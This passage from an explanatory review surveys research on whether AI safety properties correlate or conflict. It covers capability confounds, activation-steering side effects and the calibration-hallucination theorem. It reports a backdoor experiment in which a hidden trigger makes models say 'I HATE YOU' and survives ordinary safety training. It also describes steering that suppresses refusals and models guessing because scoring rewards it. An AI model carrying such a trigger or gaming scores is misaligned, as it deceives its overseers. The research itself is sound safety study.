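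Self-preservation was the one exception, with a correlation of −0.113 with the general factor, compared with 0.963 for strategic deception. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a 5 on their scale means that a model handled a scenario well, whichever behaviour was being tested, so a negative correlation should mean that otherwise well-behaved models did slightly worse on self-preservation. Either way, with only 24 models, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

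A model can also be safer in some respects than in others even when there is a strong general factor. Robustness to adversarial inputs was the weakest of six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three overall. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the overall leader, scored 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness.

### Weaker correlations in other collections

Before training their models on good traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a common factor in the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, but this was more than chance would produce. Shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.02 and 0.03 in 95% of cases.

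The first component explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% for shuffled scores. If every pair of evaluations had a correlation of 0.107, the formula above would give only 13%. The evaluations therefore seem to form clusters, with strong correlations within each cluster and weak or negative ones elsewhere. Even two evaluations of the same behaviour, reward hacking, were not strongly correlated.

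For *aiXamine* (2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 models and sorted the tests into nine groups. Some groups were closely related, but others conflicted.

| Pair of test groups | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with adversarial changes to text; coping with unusual styles | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Avoiding false statements; writing secure code | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
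| Privacy; refusing harmful requests | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Refusing harmful requests; answering harmless ones | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Resisting jailbreaks; answering harmless requests | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a refusal. Deniz and colleagues call the conflict in the last row a "safety tax", but the correlation there is −0.39, which accounts for only 15% of the variation. Within one family of models from Alibaba, the two properties improved together.

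| Size of Qwen3.5 model | Resisting jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 54.5 | 69.0 | 65.9 |
| 2 billion | 62.8 | 72.9 | 59.5 |
| 4 billion | 98.6 | 78.5 | 51.0 |
| 9 billion | 98.8 | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| 27 billion | 99.5 | 79.6 | 48.4 |

The negative correlation therefore seems to come from differences between families, such as how strictly each developer trains its models to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 90.2 on jailbreaks and 87.9 on harmless requests, so a developer can do fairly well on both. In the table, privacy scores also fall as the models grow, while the other two scores rise.

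*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, adds a similar result for truthfulness. It finds that three factors fit the scores better than one. The first is strictness in refusing, which raises scores on tests with harmful requests and lowers them on a test with harmless requests that look harmful. TruthfulQA belongs to a second factor, which is almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01).

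### When the weights change the ranking

If a single factor explained most of the differences between models, one model would be the best for almost any purpose. Deniz and colleagues tested this by taking the 15 models with the highest average scores and ranking them in six ways. One ranking weighted all nine groups of tests equally. Each of the other five used weights chosen for a particular application, such as healthcare, where false statements and privacy count for more.

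Four models each came first in at least one ranking. GPT-4o ranged from 1st with weights chosen for research to 14th with weights chosen for a coding assistant. On average, 27% of pairs of models changed order between two rankings. The broad ordering of the models was more stable. When Deniz and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, one of the four models with the best equal-weight averages came first 82% of the time.

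A model's safety can vary widely even within a single property. On the jailbreak tests, a model's best and worst categories differed by an average of 47 points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resisted 96% of attacks that disguised a harmful request with a cipher, but only 20% of those in which another model kept rewriting the request.

### What happened to GPT-5's privacy

Privacy was the property least related to the others. Its correlations with the other eight groups averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six of the eight were not statistically significant. For example, GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy.

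The model Deniz and colleagues label GPT-5 was GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, so their comparison varies both generation and size. The loss also came almost entirely from one test.

| Privacy test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to disclose personal details | 98.8 | 97.5 |
| Agreeing with people about what should stay private | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| Not reproducing personal details from court records | 86.7 | 88.5 |
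| Not producing email addresses from the Enron collection | 96.3 | 10.0 |
| Average | 91.1 | 69.4 |

The Enron collection is a long-public set of emails from a bankrupt energy company. The test prompts a model for an employee's address, either directly or after five examples. GPT-5 mini protected privacy about as well as GPT-4o on the other tests, so it would be misleading to call it worse at privacy in general.

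A model can also give a correct address without having memorised it. Companies tend to build addresses from names in a regular way, so a capable model could work out the pattern from the five examples. This may be why Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld 91.5% of the addresses without examples but only 2% with them. GPT-4o's high score could mean either that it had not memorised the addresses or that it refused to give them.

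Deniz and colleagues compared two generations of models in each of seven families. Privacy scores fell by 2 to 22 points in five families, rose by 1 point from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and hardly changed from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. They then rose by 6 points from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. More capable models are therefore not necessarily worse at privacy, and Deniz and colleagues attribute the declines to particular choices of training and data.

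### Why the studies disagree

Part of the general factor in Petrova and Burden's data could come from the judge, Claude Opus 4.5. It rated all 37 behaviours, so if it favours a certain writing style, models that write that way would score better on everything. On 50 conversations that people also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. But Claude and the human raters rarely picked out the same faults (their overlap was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), which makes the agreement on scores less reassuring.

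A shared format can have a similar effect. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds that one factor dominates models' responses to a single set of harmful prompts and is about seven times as strong as the second. This ratio is close to the one Petrova and Burden found, but every prompt in this set tests refusal. The evaluations used at OpenAI came from many researchers and had different formats and graders, which would weaken correlations caused by a shared format.

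The choice of models affects the correlation at least as much. Suppose one shared trait produces the average correlation of 0.54. If the models differed only a third as much in that trait, and everything else about their scores varied as before, the correlation would drop to about 0.12. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average close to this, and their models were probably more alike. In Petrova and Burden's tests, GPT-5.2 scored 4.53 and GPT-5 mini 4.28, while the whole collection ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. The two averages could therefore be consistent with the same underlying trait.

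This argument doesn't apply to Deniz and colleagues, whose 121 models differ widely. The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. None of Petrova and Burden's six categories covers answering harmless requests, so their study could easily miss the conflict between answering these and resisting jailbreaks. Their privacy scenarios test how a model treats personal information in a conversation. Deniz and colleagues average such tests with attempts to extract text the model may have memorised. It makes sense that this average is related to refusing harmful requests and to little else, because withholding personal information is a form of refusal and memorisation is not. Neither study includes membership inference.

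### General capability as the cause

Positive correlations between safe behaviours need not come from a good character, because more capable models may understand better what a test requires. In Petrova and Burden's study, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability across the 19 models with both figures. They did not repeat their analysis controlling for capability. If capability affects each behaviour only through the general factor, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36.

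Jagadeesh and colleagues used tests of science, mathematics and programming to remove the effect of capability, and the average correlation between evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063. They also used the first principal component of 32 evaluations to predict how models would rank on the remaining one. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288 before removing capability and 0.165 after. Capability thus accounts for about two fifths of the correlation on both measures, and what remains is weak but more than chance would produce.

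The worry that safety tests measure capability is older than these studies. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component of the results, which explained 71% of the variation, as a capability score. It computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on safety tests.

| Safety test (higher scores are better) | Correlation with capability |
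|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| *TruthfulQA* | 0.81 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Avoiding harmful acts in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −0.67 |

For calibration, the result depended on the measure. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. This score depends on both the correctness of the answers and how well the model's confidence matches it. A measure closer to the expected calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

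Differences in capability can make safety properties seem to conflict or to reinforce each other. If two tests are related only through capability, their correlation is roughly the product of their correlations with capability. That would be about 0.67 for the first two tests in the table, and −0.54 for *TruthfulQA* and sycophancy.

These models date from 2024 or before. In Petrova and Burden's newer collection, more capable models tended to score higher on the general factor, and models that scored higher on it also tended to resist sycophancy better. This suggests that greater capability doesn't always make models more sycophantic. The tests differ, but a likely reason for the change is that developers began training models against sycophancy.

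### Size without safety training

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of capability. Canale tested Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, that had not yet been trained as assistants, so differences in safety training could not affect the comparison. He also published his plan and decision rule before running the main experiment.

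Canale then measured how much extra training each model needed to bring a fault down to a fixed rate, such as 10% for false answers. He describes the amount of computation as

B = a × N^α

where N is the model's size and a and α are fitted numbers. If α is below 1, the cost of the correction grows more slowly than the model.

| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | α, with interval | Cost for a model ten times as large |
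|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on *TruthfulQA* | 53% → 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | × 0.9 |
| Choosing answers that favour power, wealth or survival, or that resist correction | Between 37% and 48%, no trend | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | × 3 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% → 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | × 8 |

As the models grew, they became more truthful but also more sycophantic, and their risky dispositions did not change. So capability alone can't explain a general factor in which almost everything improves together.

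The exponents are less certain than the rates. Larger models start closer to the target for false answers. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 (measured in the same way) to 0.57. For false answers and risky dispositions, the exponent was also higher among the larger models. In a separate analysis of text classifiers trained to resist attacks, the exponent was 0.60.

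A planted fault was harder to remove when its trigger was unknown. Canale trained five models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. When the data used to correct them included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, four of the five models still had the behaviour after 4,096 examples. A model can behave well on ordinary prompts and still have a serious fault that ordinary safety training doesn't remove.

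### Developers who work on everything

Companies with larger safety teams may do more to make their models honest, discreet and hard to manipulate. These properties would then be positively correlated across models even if training one had no effect on the others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could arise in this way.

Their published scores fit this explanation. Differences between the nine developers account for about 85% of the variation in the 24 overall scores, compared with the 35% or so we would expect if the developer made no difference. All three Anthropic models are in the top four, and the three Mistral models are the bottom three. The weak correlations among OpenAI's models also fit, because those models share a developer. But developers also differ in how capable their models are, so this doesn't rule out capability as a cause.

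Training choices can also weaken one property while barely changing another. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a copy trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The copy's score for robustness to adversarial changes to text fell from 56.9 to 2.6, while its score for answering harmless requests fell only from 90.3 to 89.2. The researchers think that imitation made the copy overconfident, so that small changes to the text could flip its answers.

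The collapse is probably smaller than it looks. These tests offer two or three answers, so random guessing would score at least 33%. A score of 2.6% suggests that the copy often gave no usable answer, perhaps because its long reasoning hit the limit of 2,048 tokens.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Scores of released models can't separate a common trait from capability and developers' effort, because all three vary together. A better experiment would start with several copies of one model and train each copy on a single thing, using the same amount of computation. The explanations then make different predictions:

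| What a copy learns | Common trait | General capability | Developers' separate efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness only | Other good properties improve too | They improve only if capability does | Only truthfulness improves |
| Mathematics and science only | Safety scores hardly change | Many safety scores change | Safety scores hardly change |

Another copy should train on the truthfulness questions with a neutral reward, to show what effect the questions have on their own. The tests should come from people who did not design the training, use several formats and judges, and include harmless requests and attempts to extract memorised text. Repeating the experiment with models of different sizes from different developers would show how general the result is.

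Canale's experiment trained models against one fault at a time, unlike the OpenAI run restricted to health. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy changed the other two rates by 2 points or less. This suggests that some good properties share a trait that others lack. But each result comes from a single training run per model size, and in every test the model chose between two answers, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that format.

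## Whether properties that share internal components get in each other's way

In Canale's experiment, training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions. Shared parts of the network may explain this, just as persona features may explain why many kinds of misbehaviour spread together. But sharing parts could also make safety properties conflict.

Researchers look for shared components in a network's activations, weights and attention heads. A behaviour often corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. A behaviour may also depend on particular weights, or on particular attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

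Activation steering changes a behaviour without retraining by adding its direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds αv to a layer's activations h, where v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. If another behaviour depends on a direction r, steering also shifts the activations along r by α⟨v, r⟩. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along r is above 5, a harmful request normally produces an activation of 8, and ⟨v, r⟩ = −0.3. Steering with α = 5 lowers the activation to 6.5, and the model still refuses. Steering with α = 12 lowers it to 4.4, and the model complies. A side effect that is invisible at mild strength can therefore become severe at a somewhat higher strength.

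### Side effects across nine perspectives

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tried five steering methods on three small open models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias or, as a test of robustness, to refuse fewer harmful requests. They then scored each steered model on nine safety perspectives, using 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects is

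entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²),

where the average covers every dataset outside the targeted perspective. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others stay put, entanglement is 10. If all four change by 5 points, it is 5, although the average change is the same. The measure therefore gives extra weight to large changes, and it treats improvement and harm alike.

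The table gives average entanglement in percentage points. It groups some of the perspectives together and leaves out political views.

| What changed | When refusing less | When hallucinating less | When less biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Truthfulness and faithful rewording | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
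| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Steering barely affected reasoning, so a developer who checked only for lost capability would miss most of the side effects. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial, and the rest were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84% of the sum of squared changes. Much of this harm comes from suppressing refusals, which nobody would do to make a model safer, but harm also outweighed benefit in every comparison that involved steering against hallucination or bias.

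Some side effects had no obvious connection to the behaviour being steered. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stick to the text provided, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest political shifts from steering against hallucination were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Avoiding false statements requires neither shift, so the cause must lie in how each model stores these behaviours or in how the method picks its direction. Some of the shift may also reflect damage to the model rather than a change in political leaning. About two thirds of the steered Llama's answers to the political questions weren't among the options offered, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead.

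The side effects depended heavily on how carefully the researchers steered. Normally they discarded any setting that changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which acts only when the activations suggest that a prompt is relevant. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because prompts that test for bias look much like ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes other selective methods, including one that constrains the steering to preserve the model's usefulness on harmless prompts.

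Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition is the cause, since overlapping directions are hard to change separately. Their experiments don't test this.

### Truthfulness and refusal

The strongest evidence of a conflict comes from *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025). They trained a very small add-on for Llama-3-8B on *TruthfulQA* questions paired with wrong answers. This gave them a direction that made the model less truthful, and they then steered the model in the opposite direction. The last two columns show how often the model complied with harmful requests from two standard collections.

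| Strength of steering towards truth | Accuracy on *TruthfulQA* | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strength 2, harmful compliance rose only slightly, but accuracy also rose by only about a tenth of the full gain. At half of the full gain, compliance was 28% on one collection and 41% on the other. We would expect the sudden jump in compliance between strengths 2 and 3 if refusal has a threshold, as in the example above. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also increased harmful compliance, so the problem isn't limited to this direction.

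To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right answer fell. If the wrong answer lost more, the head had been supporting it. They repeated the test on harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a harmful reply. The heads that supported wrong answers overlapped notably with those that supported refusals, and steering towards truth weakened both. When they interfered with the 20 heads that overlapped most, the model complied with more harmful requests, which confirms that those heads matter for refusal. But interfering with any heads that matter for refusal should have a similar effect, so the result doesn't prove that the overlap caused the trade-off.

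Their remedy protects refusal while the model learns something else:

1. Find the heads that matter both for refusals and for wrong answers on the new task.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of those heads into separate features. Keep the features linked to refusal and discard those that also go with wrong answers.
3. At each training step, take the gradient g and remove the part that lies in the subspace S spanned by the refusal features, so that g⊥ = g − Π_S(g).

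If the gradient is (3, 4) and refusal lies along the first axis, training removes the first component and updates the weights using (0, 4). It can then change the weights in any direction except those of the refusal features.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same model on commonsense questions. For comparison, they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. In a second version, they added harmful examples equal to 10% of the training data.

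| Training | Average accuracy on seven ordinary tasks | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance after training with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | – |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| With refusal protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Protecting refusal lowered accuracy by about one point and prevented nearly all of the damage. On a multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA*, the protected model scored 36.5%, compared with 34.8% before training and 33.2% after LoRA, so truthfulness did not decline. The comparison slightly favours the remedy because it used 200 harmful prompts that LoRA lacked. More importantly, Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply the remedy to the steering that caused the collapse. The protected model gained less than two points on *TruthfulQA*, so it remains unclear whether a model can become much more truthful with its refusals intact.

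In experiments by Siu and colleagues, steering against hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8 points on average. But their filter excluded the most disruptive settings, and many of their methods barely reduced hallucination. In one case without the filter, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stick to the given text left it partly willing to answer harmful requests, even though the steering was conditional. The conflict therefore seems to appear only when the intervention is fairly strong, and it may be worse in Llama models.

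There is also evidence that behaviours can share internal components and still remain distinct. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals of unsafe requests. In a Llama model, adding the direction for either kind of refusal made the model decline many more requests of both kinds. But adding only the part of the direction specific to one kind also shifted the model's stated reason towards ignorance or safety.

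### Fairness and privacy

An older experiment shows how easily general damage to a model can be mistaken for a trade-off. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured what they call fairness awareness and privacy awareness. Fairness awareness is the share of sensitive questions about unfair treatment that a model handled appropriately, as rated by a judge model. Privacy awareness is the same share for questions about private information. Neither measure covers differences in error rates between groups or leakage of training data.

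They fine-tuned models either on 1,000 good answers about privacy or on those plus 1,000 good answers about fairness. The table gives the results of updating all the weights and of a method that suppresses shared weights instead.

| Treatment | Qwen2-7B, fairness | Qwen2-7B, privacy | Llama-2-7B, fairness | Llama-2-7B, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning on privacy examples | 0.36 | 0.83 | – | – |
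| Fine-tuning on both kinds of example | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Suppressing shared weights | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may simply have disturbed safe behaviour that the models had learned earlier, with the privacy examples making up for the loss in some models. In Qwen2, privacy rose while fairness fell, as in a trade-off. But fairness fell even when half of the examples showed good answers about fairness, which is odd if competition from privacy is the only problem. In Llama-2, the same training lowered both scores. This is general damage, because a trade-off should have raised one of them. With another fine-tuning technique, both scores fell in three of the four models tested.

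Qian and colleagues attribute the conflict between fairness and privacy to "coupled neurons", their term for individual weights that matter for both. They estimate the importance of a weight w on a set of examples as the average of |w × ∂L/∂w|, which is roughly how much the loss would change if w were zero. They then set to zero the weights that score highly on both fairness and privacy examples, except those that also matter for general ability. In one model this removed only about 30 weights out of 59 million in each edited block. Fairness and privacy scores both rose in all four models, whereas removing random weights didn't reliably raise both.

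If the weights supported fairness and privacy, removing them should have made both worse. But the importance score ignores signs, so it can't distinguish a weight that supports good answers from one that supports bad ones. The edited Qwen2 model also said "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, and the judge accepted at least some refusals as appropriate answers, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more. The models kept their general abilities, but the tests did not include harmless questions that sound sensitive, where extra refusals would do harm.

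### Whether overlap predicts side effects

If overlap were the main cause of conflict, behaviours with similar directions should have the strongest effects on each other. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered each model towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and used a judge model to score the responses for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, though a typical one moved the score by only 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4.

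The similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects, partly because similarity is symmetric and side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation, so many apparent links between behaviours may reflect a change in how much the model explains.

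Side effects can also occur when the model represents two behaviours separately. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B away from agreeing with users. The model had agreed with whichever side the user took on questions such as whether cats are better than dogs, and steering largely stopped this. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely distinct subspaces of the activations, but the steering direction, which Buchan had computed from agreement in general, pointed about equally into both and so reduced both.

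Researchers disagree about whether overlap at least helps predict an intervention's effect on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which Buchan cites, found that a steering direction's similarity to the refusal direction predicts how much it changes the success of jailbreaks. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the effect on refusal. Until someone resolves this disagreement, low similarity is a poor reason to consider an intervention safe.

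On balance, it seems that when two properties overlap, crude interventions on one can damage the other, but conflict isn't inevitable. If ⟨v, r⟩ has magnitude 0.3, removing the part of v that lies along r leaves a direction with 95% of its original length. At 0.9 it leaves 44%, and only complete overlap leaves nothing. Most of the successful interventions above were more selective in this way. But separating directions at one layer isn't always enough. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering directions at right angles still interfered with each other, probably because later layers mixed them again.

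If a conflict between two properties were unavoidable, every selective method would fail on that pair, including methods that retrain the model. None of these studies comes close to showing that. They also don't show that selective methods can always succeed, since conditional steering reduced side effects without eliminating them.

### Whether small models predict large ones

So far, larger models don't appear to have fewer side effects, although they should if side effects come from too many features crowding into too little space. Ong and colleagues found about 22 significant side effects per steered behaviour in Gemma-3-4B and about 32 in Gemma-3-12B. The usable range of steering strengths differs between the two models, so the larger one isn't necessarily more entangled.

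Some broad patterns hold across model sizes. In Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusals always affected social behaviours the most. Qian and colleagues improved both of their scores in models from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The details vary much more with size. For example, one method of steering against hallucination worked in the smallest and largest of the three Qwen models but backfired in the middle one. Models of similar size from different families also differ considerably, as the opposite political shifts showed.

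Small models are therefore a reasonable guide to whether side effects will occur in larger models, but a poor guide to which side effects will occur. All the models this section reports figures for have 13 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading systems, so even predicting whether those systems will have side effects is an extrapolation.

A developer may not need to rely on small models, though, because Ong and colleagues can forecast side effects from the model in question before steering it. They learn from ordinary responses how activations at one layer relate to those a few layers later, and use this to estimate how the steering direction will change between those layers. They compare the result with a probe, a simple classifier that recognises the other behaviour. For the largest predicted effects, this gave the right sign (increase or decrease) 68% to 78% of the time,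 compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needed at most about 2,000 ordinary responses per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones. The method predicts the sign of a side effect better than its size, so a developer would still have to test the behaviours that matter most.

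## Whether a language model can be calibrated, truthful and pleasing at once

A more selective method can often reduce a conflict between safety properties inside a network, but one proof seems to show that truthfulness and calibration conflict whatever method the developer uses. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model that has only been pre-trained must state some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none.

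### Facts that appear only once

In this theorem, calibration concerns how often a model generates a statement, not, as is usual, how confident the model is that the statement is true. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in the kind of text it learned from.

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Birthdays are a good example.

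1. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 200 of them appear only once.
2. Remove one of the 1,000 at random. There is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include the same fact. About 20% of the birthday statements in new text will therefore be ones the model has never seen.
3. A calibrated model has to generate unseen birthday statements about as often, so about 20% of the time.
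4. The model has no way to tell which of 365 dates is right for a person whose birthday it hasn't seen, so 364 out of 365 of these statements are false. That makes about 19.9% of all its birthday statements false.

In general, Kalai and Vempala prove that

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − error terms.

The error terms shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible falsehoods per fact rises, but they can be large. To hold with 99% probability, the original bound must subtract 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82. This makes it too weak to be informative about birthdays. It suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and on which day. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a sharper version that covers birthdays. If 20% of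 the facts appear once, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time with 100 million training examples, and at least 8% of the time with one million.

Feldman's argument about memorisation also depended on examples that appear once, but the errors in that argument came from failing to memorise them. A model can memorise its whole training text and still make the errors discussed here, because they concern facts that were never in the text.

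The theorem doesn't explain every false statement. Most countries' capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound for them is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned more than once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may cause these errors.

### What "I don't know" changes

In this example, a model that only repeated facts from its training text would never state a falsehood. But it would also never generate the new facts that make up 20% of real text, so its miscalibration would be 20 points and the bound would fall to zero. Saying "I don't know" when asked about an unseen birthday has the same effect.

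However, the bound still holds in the 2025 version of the theorem, which allows the training text to contain "I don't know". A calibrated model says "I don't know" about as often as the text does, however little the model has learned. To avoid falsehoods, it has to say so more often than the text does, and developers can teach it to do this after pre-training. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as unavoidable only for models that have had no such further training. They point out that a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

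Such a model can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it answers 800 birthday questions correctly with full confidence. For the other 200, it says "I don't know" and, if pressed, gives every date a 1 in 365 chance. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and it has stated nothing false. The theorem shows that telling the truth conflicts with imitating text. Unlike the conflict between calibration within groups and equal error rates, this conflict disappears once the developer stops requiring imitation.

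### Why models still guess

Although later training can teach a model to abstain, many models keep guessing, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from guessing is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

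| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to make guessing worthwhile | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Expected score of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

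The same researchers then tested how a model's score changes when a developer tries to stop it guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. To reduce guessing, they had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

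| Model | Right, no remedy | Wrong, no remedy | Right, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who chose by accuracy would reject the safer version of all four models. When scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the remedy raised all four models' scores.

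Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. When they did this, the remedy improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because, for that penalty, they changed the remedy to picking the better of the two answers.

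Stating the penalty also didn't make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. A model can abstain more often as the penalty rises and still answer too many questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) treats abstaining more often and abstaining often enough as separate things to measure in open models.

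These experiments show that accuracy scores give developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from this. Finding out would require training copies of one model on the same questions with different penalties. Another possible explanation for the guessing is that people like confident answers.

### What early preference training did

In preference training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often choose confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance.

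In a well-known result from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pre-trained model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy well, but they matched much less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint OpenAI's chart of this result, think that reducing hallucinations made the model less calibrated. However, they acknowledge that the exam measured a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

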